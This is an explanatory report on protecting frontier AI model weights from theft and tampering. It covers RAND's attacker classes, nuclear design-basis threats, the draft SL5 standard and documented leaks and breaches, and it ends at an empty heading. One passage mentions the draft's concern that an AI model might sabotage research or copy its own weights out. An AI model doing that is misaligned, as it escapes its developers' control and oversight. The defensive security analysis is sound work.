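# Protecting frontier AI model weights with critical infrastructure security rules

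## What model weights are, where they are kept and why existing rules may not fit

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model uses them in an enormous number of multiplications and additions to turn a question into an answer. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from roughly random values and adjusting them for weeks or months on thousands of processors until the model's outputs are good. The result is a file, and a copy of that file is enough to run the model on suitable hardware.

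The weights file for a frontier model (one at or near the most capable level of its day) is expensive to make but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, figures that newer models have long since exceeded. The report put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

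Power grids, nuclear plants, chemical sites and buildings that hold state secrets all operate under security rules. Similar rules could also cover the data centres that hold frontier model weights. How well that would work depends on what needs protecting, who is in charge of it, and what kind of loss the existing rules are meant to prevent.

### The file and its copies

Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes, so take a round number. A common format for weights uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per number. A model with one trillion weights then needs

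$10^{12} \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 2\ \text{terabytes}$

which is the capacity of one ordinary external hard drive. Fewer bits per weight make a smaller file: 1 terabyte at eight bits, half a terabyte at four.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 for anyone to download in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), so it would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Most of the difference comes from the model's 4-bit format (hfviewer, *Kimi K3, previewed*, 2026). Four bits per parameter would give 1.4 terabytes, and the rest is presumably scaling factors and parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

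A developer seldom has just one copy of a model's weights. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which the run can resume after a failure. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that hardware in very dense clusters breaks daily and sometimes hourly, and that one broken machine can halt a run that takes weeks. Training a large model without checkpoints is therefore impractical. But a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, points out in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). A checkpoint saved late in a run is close to the finished product. After training, the developer makes more copies for testing and further tuning, and loads the weights into the memory of every group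 of processors that runs the model for customers.

An AI company's secrets include its training data, source code, know-how and model architecture (the structure into which the weights fit), as well as the weights themselves. RAND singled out the weights for two reasons. First, they combine everything that went into training, so a thief who takes them avoids gathering the data, developing the algorithms and paying for the computing. Second, they are easier to guard than the other secrets, because an engineer can memorise an architecture but not a trillion numbers, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a company can centralise its weights on secured servers, while its know-how is spread across documents, chats and employees' memories. It adds that the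 weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

### Four zones and several owners

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones.

- The **computing zone** holds the racks of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, and the very fast networks that join them. Weights are in use here, in memory attached to the chips.
- The **data storage zone** holds training data, checkpoints and finished models on several tiers of storage, some fast and some merely large.
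- The **access zone** faces the outside world. Users and administrators log in through it, customers' requests arrive at a gateway in it, and dedicated machines move bulk data in and out.
- The **management zone** is where operators configure the machines, hand out permissions, keep logs and watch for intruders. It reaches the servers over a management network, a separate set of connections that controls firmware and power and keeps working even when a server's own operating system is off.

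Weights are stored in the second zone and used in the first. The other two zones matter just as much, because weights can leave through one and the other can be used to change the settings of everything else. The zones can also be in different buildings. Some developers spread a single training run over several sites joined by long-distance fibre, so model data routinely travels between them.

RAND considered the file's size helpful to defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or stop than that of a small document. That seems right for an ordinary office network, but size helps less in a facility built to move data in bulk. Guo and Tomlinson include the speed at which data can leave among their concerns about insiders. They mention that some high-security sites could limit how fast data passes through the gateways, which would restore some of the advantage.

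Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling equipment, the supply chain and the staff out of the four zones. NIST plans to cover all of these in related work. The older infrastructure rules are most useful in these areas, which are also the ones an AI company is least likely to run itself.

A developer may build and run its own site. It may rent computers from a cloud provider. Or there may be a colocation arrangement, in which one company owns the building and another owns the computers inside it. Contracts vary, but control typically falls out like this:

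| Part of the site | Developer's own site | Rented from a cloud provider | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, checkpoints, training code | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Computing and storage hardware | Developer | Cloud provider | Owner of the computers |
| Logins, gateway, data transfers | Developer | Developer and cloud provider | Developer and owner of the computers |
| Management network and firmware | Developer | Cloud provider | Owner of the computers |
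| Building, power, cooling, guards | Developer | Cloud provider | Landlord |

The "owner of the computers" in the last column can be the developer or a cloud provider, and a cloud provider may rent its building from another company, so up to three companies may control physical access to the weights file. Every column also includes contractors, who build the halls, guard the doors and service the cooling. Hardware breaks every day, so somebody has to come in daily to replace it.

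This makes it hard to say who is responsible for security. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem on shared sites. The model's owner wants its weights safe from everyone else, the users want their data kept private, and the operator worries that a tenant's software will attack the site. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, reads the draft as sharing responsibility among all of them while putting more of the practical burden on operators. FAI avoided the difficulty by studying only training sites with a single owner and a single tenant, so its findings describe a best case. It warned that other ownership models would complicate matters considerably. One licensee is usually responsible for a nuclear plant's fence, guards and reactor, but at a rented AI cluster, the company with the most to lose from a theft may have no control over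 the site's physical security.

### Theft, tampering and outage

Security specialists sort harms to information under confidentiality, integrity and availability. For weights these come down to three quite different events.

Theft is a loss of confidentiality, in which an unauthorized person gets a copy of the weights. Tampering is a loss of integrity, in which someone alters the weights, a checkpoint or the training data so that the model behaves differently from how its developer intended, perhaps only in rare circumstances. Faulty chips can also corrupt a model without an attacker, by making calculation errors that go unreported. An outage is a loss of availability, and its causes range from a flood of requests that need a lot of computation to an attack on the cooling system.

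Measures that protect against outages can conflict with those that protect against theft. The standard protection against an outage is redundancy, which for a model means keeping more checkpoints in more places, and each extra copy is another that could be stolen. The two goals can also conflict when an operator suspects an intruder. Disconnecting the cluster at once to investigate would help guard against theft but would reduce availability, and FAI points out that the cost of idle computing time complicates this kind of decision. A rule that rewards uptime could therefore leave weights more vulnerable to theft than they would be with no rule.

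Most existing infrastructure regulation is meant either to keep a service running, as with electricity, or to prevent a physical release, as with radiation or toxic gas. Those failures are hard to miss. People notice a blackout within seconds, and repairing the line fully restores the supply. Nuclear and chemical regulators also worry about theft, but when material is stolen, staff can detect the loss by weighing what is left.

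A thief can steal model weights by copying them and leaving the original in place. The model keeps serving customers, so the developer may discover the theft late or never. Even if it does find out, there is nothing to repair and no way to get the copy back. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It is therefore unclear how far rules built around visible and mostly repairable failures can protect model weights.

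Rules for classified information are the exception, since they deal with secrets that somebody can copy without leaving a trace. But they come from a setting where a state can lock a secret document in a room and let a few vetted people read it. RAND noted that the usual commercial uses of a frontier model need it to be online and highly available, which limits how far its developer can isolate it. The developer has to keep the weights secret while using them to answer queries from the public, and neither the power industry nor the intelligence services have had to manage quite that combination.

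Few security rules have been written specifically for AI data centres. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that these sites had mostly been treated as ordinary data centres or general critical infrastructure, with no separate effort to address their particular security needs. A year later, Guo and Tomlinson still found no established standards specific to AI data centres. Their own text is a voluntary draft on which NIST took comments until late September 2026. FAI took a milder view, judging common security standards sound for the settings they were written for and many of their controls still useful. But it found that the standards do not properly treat weights and checkpoints as assets, and lack a shared vocabulary for events such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering.

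### What a theft costs, and how long secrecy pays

One risk of theft is misuse. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut people off. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without these controls and can also remove the refusals that training put in. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) makes this point about models that anyone may download, and it applies equally to stolen ones.

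A state or a large company could also run a very large model without much difficulty. Willison recorded that when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, seven companies were already offering the model through one marketplace, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Those companies own serious hardware, so an amateur with a hard drive could not do the same.

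The other harm from theft is the loss of a technical lead. A rival that steals weights gets the result of the training run without paying for it, and may also learn something about how the developer did it. This hurts the company commercially, and it is also a strategic loss where governments see frontier models as a matter of national security.

However, good open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different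 index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

The gap between open and closed models looks somewhat wider for hacking skills, which bear more directly on misuse. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated it at six to seven months in October, but warned that some scores rest on only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. US government testers found a similar gap in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). An open model released in June 2026 had cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed model from February 2026, and overall capabilities similar to those of one from December 2025.

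Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. If so, the public tests understate the lag.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that if a model is kept secret, it will be two to ten months before anyone can download one about as good. This limits what weight security can achieve, and anyone who proposes spending billions on it should explain why that delay is worth the money.

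The published figures may understate the lead an intruder could steal, because they all compare models that the public can already reach. Raschka cautions that the laboratories may have hit the same scores earlier in private, and an intruder in a frontier developer's data centre might find the unreleased model. Even a few months can matter a lot in security work, where defenders with early access to a strong model can find and fix flaws before attackers have its equal.

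The gap also depends on companies with strong models continuing to give them away. It may depend partly on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation on a large scale, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, but if developers found a way to prevent it, open models might fall further behind, and the secured weights would be worth more.

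Infrastructure law fits model weights poorly partly because the weights stay secret for only a short time. A nuclear plant needs guarding for decades, for much the same reasons throughout. A particular weights file may need strong protection for only a year or so, and RAND observed that securing individual copies is pointless once the developer publishes the file. By then the same building will probably hold the model's successor, so a security duty tied to the building would have to continue indefinitely. A duty tied to the model instead would need a way to end.

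## Deciding which attackers a data centre must withstand

Whether a building is secure depends on who is attacking it. A locked door keeps out passers-by and a guard keeps out most burglars, but a foreign intelligence service would probably get past both. The choice of which attackers to withstand therefore determines much of what security will cost. A regulator makes that choice for American nuclear sites and writes it into law, while AI developers mostly make it themselves.

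### The nuclear design-basis threat

A design-basis threat is an official description of the attacker that a facility must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has set these descriptions in its regulations since 1979 and revises them when it thinks the dangers have changed. The current wording is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*.

The NRC's design basis threat rule covers two threats. Radiological sabotage is an attack meant to release radiation. Theft or diversion means taking a "formula quantity" of weapons-usable material, which is 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kilograms of plutonium. When it rewrote the rule, the NRC (2007) explained that the sabotage threat generally applies to power reactors and to the fuel plants that handle the most sensitive material, while the theft threat generally applies only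 to those fuel plants.

The public description of the attackers is quite vivid:

- They may come as one group, several groups or scattered individuals, through one entrance or many, by force, stealth or deception.
- They have good training, including military skills, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to go for.
- They have help from inside, either passive (information) or active (disabling alarms, joining the fight).
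- They carry silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents, and they have vehicles for land and water.

A site must also plan for an internal threat, a cyber attack, and bombs delivered by vehicle or boat. Some classes of licensee need not plan for the bombs.

The regulation's lists for sabotage and theft are almost word for word the same, but the two call for different defences. Guards can still stop a thief on the way out, whereas a saboteur only has to reach the right pump. Similarly, stealing model weights requires a way to get the data out, while tampering with them doesn't. A rule for protecting weights would need nearly the reverse of the regulation's emphasis, because this part of it has several paragraphs on guns and vehicles but only three words on "a cyber attack", with the detail in other rules.

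The public text describes the kinds of attacker a plant must defend against, but not how many attackers or how large a bomb. The NRC shares those details only with licensees and others who need to know them.

Each licensee uses the full description to draw up its own security and contingency plans, and must be able to defend the site with "high assurance". The description can also change after a licence is granted. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* records that the commission imposed new threats by order in April 2003, then made similar requirements general through the 2007 rule.

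A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, exempts reactor operators from having to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. The NRC has described the design-basis threat as the most that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to fight off, and the government is responsible for anything worse.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

The nearest thing to a design-basis threat for model weights is the scheme that RAND (2024) set out in its report on weight security. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that ought to stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the same attackers in their report on algorithmic know-how. In outline, the classes are:

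| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Typical case | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker, moderate effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Standard operation by a capable intelligence agency | SL4 |
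| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation by one of the strongest states | SL5 |

The budgets are upper limits and cover only the operation itself. States in the top two classes already have infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, which they can reuse for each target.

OC3 includes both crime syndicates and disgruntled researchers. A researcher has much less money than a syndicate but may already have access to the weights. RAND grouped the two because stopping either takes about the same investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A company that says it meets SL3 should therefore have defences against both.

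RAND's security levels also offer less assurance as the attackers get stronger. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers. The latter is much weaker than the "high assurance" that the NRC demands.

To decide what each class of attacker could do, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks,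 nontrivial access to data or networks, unauthorized physical access, supply chain attacks and human intelligence.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The hypothetical target was an average technology company with only SL1 security, plus the specific defence the attack was meant to overcome. RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate in person. The published scores are a rough "center of mass" of opinion rather than averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND also discarded claims that existing evidence contradicted.

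RAND used these scores to assign defences to security levels. It generally placed each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it guards against. Eight attack vectors were infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so the defences against them appear only at the highest security levels.

A score describes one operation, and a determined attacker can try again. Suppose that a developer's defences stop 95% of serious attempts, and that ten independent attempts come in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

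$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$

These invented numbers illustrate a real effect. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all its targets.

Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, so some estimates presumably rest on a handful of opinions. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals and about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about states, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence operations, the areas that infrastructure rules would most affect. For attacks specific to AI, they agreed mainly that nobody knew the right estimates.

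RAND thought its scores were more likely to understate the threat than overstate it. Many of its government contacts said that most of the top-end state attacks they knew about had never become public. Estimates based on the cost of an attack can also mislead, because a state that has already paid for a tool can reuse it cheaply. However, a frontier developer today should be harder to steal from than RAND's hypothetical company with SL1 security.

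American intelligence agencies had judged that several foreign services could penetrate and disrupt critical infrastructure in the United States. RAND concluded that those sectors lacked the requirements and resources for consistent security against foreign states. This weakens the case for adopting infrastructure rules wholesale.

### The draft standard for the top level

RAND did not intend its benchmarks as a standard, but the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, is trying to turn the top one into a standard that a company could build to. Version 0.1 of the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts RAND's strongest attacker almost unchanged: the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

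A billion dollars is more than ten times the training cost that RAND quoted for GPT-4, so a state with enough chips and engineers would have done better to train its own model of that generation than to spend that much stealing one. The draft's main example, however, is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, where a model is worth more for the research it does in-house than for the customers it serves. A rival might spend a great deal to steal such a model or, failing that, to wreck it.

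The draft covers more than theft. It protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the most important models, the research behind them, and their inputs and outputs. Each organisation decides for itself which models need this protection. The draft also treats an AI model that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider, though this version has no measures specific to that risk.

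The Task Force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028/2029, but doesn't ask them to operate at that level now. It calls this "optionality", meaning that a laboratory should be able to start operating at SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings that meet intelligence-agency specifications, chips with stronger protections, a five-tier vetting system, and networks with no outside connection.

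It is still a preliminary draft. Its acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI but state that this does not imply endorsement. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for researchers who might join the work, says the next version is under way.

Thiergart and colleagues begin with three open questions. The first is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. The second is whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in outside data, such as examples planted to corrupt a model in training. The third is whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites against a state. If it can't, large amounts of data would have to move between the most secure areas on physical media, which might rule out training one model across several sites. The answer to any of these questions could force a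 redesign, and resolving the first may require new law.

### What developers say they can stop

The companies' published targets are well below this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it first activated in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. At the time, Anthropic described the security half of these protections as guarding weights against non-state attackers. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, and it covered states only if they used methods that were already known. This is close to RAND's OC3 without the most difficult insiders.

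The industry-wide column is more demanding. It calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can either replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons or automate research. Anthropic will not commit to following that column unilaterally. For automated research, its own plan includes "moonshot" security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers, and logs of all critical AI development work, which an AI searches for threats. These may prove valuable, but a research project is not evidence of which attackers the company can stop today.

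Even the recommendations in the ambitious column fall below the draft standard. The Task Force wants SL5 mainly because of laboratories close to automating AI research, while Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for much the same situation. Anthropic's policy also calls for a strong argument that theft would not help even teams backed by top-tier states. But by RAND's definitions, SL4 stops most of a state's standard operations, and stopping its top-priority operations requires SL5. Either Anthropic expects its models not to become top-priority targets, or the two parts of its recommendation are not quite consistent.

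The best published comparison for Google DeepMind and OpenAI is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report. It discusses the companies' frameworks from the first half of 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. By definition, SL2 does not cover attacks by crime syndicates, insiders or states. OpenAI, in Nevo's reading, did not commit to any concrete security measure or benchmark, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The comparison is more than a year old and is not a full account of either company's security, because Nevo was arguing for a government programme and quoted only the thresholds for weapons.

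Actual defences may be better or worse than the promises. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the Task Force, informally estimated in a May 2025 talk that most frontier laboratories were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). The companies had not published anything that would let an outsider check.

### Who gets to choose the attacker

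Unlike a nuclear licensee, which cannot decide that the attackers in its design-basis threat have become too expensive to resist, an AI developer can make that decision for itself. Anthropic has shown how this happens. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under its old policy, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful developer that falls behind leaves less careful ones in the lead.

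Anthropic's argument is a fair description of a race, and it applies equally to every company in it, so each has a reason to plan for a weaker attacker than it would like. Nevo adds that a company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone steals or corrupts its model. A regulator that sets a common threat removes the disadvantage of going first, at least among the companies it can reach. According to a separate RAND study of security regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, the bodies that set them up did so because they believed market forces would not produce adequate safeguards. The European Union's Code of Practice is a partial step towards a common threat, as it has the developers that sign it name the attackers they defend against.

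Anthropic's policy also includes the idea that developers or states covered by the same credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. This idea has no obvious nuclear parallel. It would make the list of attackers depend partly on diplomacy, so the list could suddenly grow if an agreement collapsed.

Nuclear security rules are least suited to model weights where they hand responsibility for defence to the state. A rule like 10 CFR 50.13 for model weights would excuse developers from defending against foreign governments, and so from nearly all OC4 and OC5 attacks, leaving them to meet roughly SL3. This works for a reactor because an armed attack is obvious, and police and soldiers can respond while the guards hold out. A theft of weights can go unnoticed, in which case the state can't respond. Foreign states are also the main reason to protect weights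 beyond SL3, so excluding them would defeat most of the rule's purpose.

The government would therefore have to help in advance. Nevo proposes faster security clearances so that companies can see classified warnings, and quarterly test attacks led by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA. A workable rule might define one type of attacker that all developers must withstand, as the NRC does for nuclear plants, and specify which parts of the defence the state will supply. Otherwise, the regulator would be requiring private companies to defend against foreign intelligence services on their own.

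The attacker may not be the right place to start. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of workshop slides on defending an AI data centre against a nation state, treat "threat first" thinking as tactics. Their strategy starts with the losses the owner cannot accept and then shapes the design, including how connected the site is, how material moves through it and how many people need to be there. The advantage is that these losses change more slowly than attackers do, especially now that attackers have AI to help them. But the owner still has to know when to stop spending on security, which requires some idea of who might attack.

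### Whether SL5 is attainable

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed about what would be enough. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation.

The pessimists have a good argument, because the weights have to stay in daily use. Each connection, supplier and engineer that makes this possible gives an attacker a possible way in, and a state that has made stealing the weights a top priority can spend years trying. Some sceptics add that companies would never accept the isolation and supply-chain limits that real protection requires, and would install something weaker and call it SL5.

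The other objection is that SL5 would be expensive and would slow companies down. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them. Thiergart, who called SL5 "really, really hard", warned that government clearances are too slow for AI companies and that many of their key technical staff are not American citizens. She also warned that the usual practice of compartmentalising information would make research prohibitively slow, and that frontier engineers would not willingly move to the desert to be near the machines. Whether a developer could keep running its models at SL5 at all was, she said, an open question.

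The Task Force replies that it is asking for the ability to reach SL5, and that no one has to pay the full price yet. It also has in mind a laboratory that uses a model mainly for its own research and can therefore cut the model off from the internet, whereas the sceptics have in mind a busy public service. A defence that sometimes fails can still be worth having because, in Thiergart's words, "we can make it a lot more expensive for adversaries to attack us."

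The newest evidence partly supports the Task Force. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for SL5 sites that run trained models, with strict separation between parts of the system and links that carry data in only one direction. It concludes that such a site can be built today with proven technologies, which is a real change from 2024. But the design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It does not cover training, and most paying customers would find it very inconvenient. It also has yet to be prototyped, and RAND's next step is to do that along with detailed engineering.

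Timing may be the weakest part of the plan. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concedes that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive too late for the automation of AI research, which is when the group thinks it matters most. The six-month switch to SL5 has a similar problem. Open models catch up within months, so if a developer waits until it has a dangerous model before starting the switch, much of the time in which the weights are worth keeping secret could have passed before the protection is complete. The weights would also have spent those six months in a less secure building. For the option to be worth much, a developer would have to use it before training the model, when the developer has the least evidence that the expense is justified.

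## Documented breaches and what they show

As of early December 2026, no court has found that a state stole the weights of a closed frontier model, and no government or developer appears to have announced such a theft. Assessments of the threat to weights from attackers in RAND's top two classes therefore still rest on expert judgement.

Model weights have leaked, thieves have taken design secrets, outsiders have used a model before its release, and hackers linked to China have broken into one of the largest cloud providers. Most of these cases involved someone with some legitimate access.

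### Leaks by approved users

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum, where anyone could download them. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a cheap memory stick. Meta has not publicly named the leaker, who presumably had approved access or got the files from someone who did. The company acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta that June to ask how it had weighed the risk.

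The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded one of its models to Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in a post that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. His post is the only official account. The leaked copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer identify which recipient a file came from. Mensch suggested only that the uploader "might consider attribution" and didn't demand that they take the model down.

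These are presumably the one or two irreversible leaks that RAND counted in 2024. They became known almost immediately because the leakers published what they had. A thief who wanted a private copy would not have revealed the theft this way.

Neither company could control a copy of its weights after sending it out. A recipient's promise not to share the weights is easy to break, and a watermark can only help identify who broke it. Both companies had accepted some of this risk, since Meta was handing its weights to outsiders and Mensch said Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly". The leaks therefore provide little evidence about how well a developer can guard weights it never sends out.

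### Know-how taken from Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres where the company trains and runs large models. According to the indictment, as described in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he copied confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Google seems to have discovered this only around the end of 2023, about 19 months after the first upload.

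The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes secrets about Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and the network cards that connect them. It lists no model weights among them, although Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about the models.

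Google's software for catching confidential data leaving its network did not catch Ding for almost a year. The company also missed non-technical warning signs. In June 2022 a young Chinese technology company offered Ding the post of chief technology officer. He then spent nearly five months in China, where he took part in its meetings with investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company and was running it while still employed by Google. Google lacked effective monitoring of employees it already trusted. A background check at hiring would probably have found nothing, because prosecutors say the thefts began three years after he started.

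In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but in August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts and left the theft convictions in place. The judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

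On 1 September the judge sentenced the former Google engineer to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000.

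The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the government proved theft but did not prove a connection to a state. This matters when the case is cited in favour of nuclear-style protection, because on the surviving evidence Ding was an employee with commercial ambitions, which puts him in RAND's middle category of attacker, OC3. Anthropic's current standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so a company could meet it and still be vulnerable to someone like him.

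Less is known about a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, Jackson (2024) relays a New York Times report, based on anonymous sources, that a hacker took details of how the company designed its AI from an online forum where staff discussed their work. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* adds that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models.

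OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public, on the grounds that nobody had stolen information about customers or partners. Jackson reports that they did not tell law enforcement either, because they did not believe the hacker had links to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024, at least 15 months after the intrusion. OpenAI has never published how long the hacker had access or how the company discovered the intrusion, and there is no official investigation to consult.

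Attributing an intrusion is difficult even for governments. The executives may well have been right about the hacker, but when a company decides for itself that no state was involved, nobody with better intelligence checks its conclusion. The weak point was a place where employees talked, so an isolated server for the weights would have made no difference. This fits the warning from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that know-how is spread through chats and documents.

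### A state inside a cloud provider

The best-documented state operation that bears on weight security was a theft of email in May and June 2023. Hackers whom Microsoft and the US government link to China read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They used a stolen signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems relied on to confirm that a user had logged in properly.

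The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel of officials and industry specialists, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. A separate flaw let the key open accounts it should not have been able to open.

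State Department analysts, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion about a month after it began, using detailed activity logs for which the department had paid extra. Microsoft never established how the hackers had obtained the key. It published a theory in September 2023, later realised that it had no evidence for the theory, and corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

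The Board did not report any theft of model weights, but Microsoft was OpenAI's main cloud provider at the time. AI developers that rent computers rely on their provider's systems for keys and logins, so a developer could secure its own systems perfectly and still be exposed by a key that belongs to someone else. A rule that binds only the developer would not address this risk. The provider also may not be the first to detect an intrusion by a state, even if it is one of the largest technology companies in the world.

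No breach at an AI developer has had a comparable public investigation. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, while they were examining another intrusion linked to China, this one at American telephone companies.

### Unreleased models and secrets in 2026

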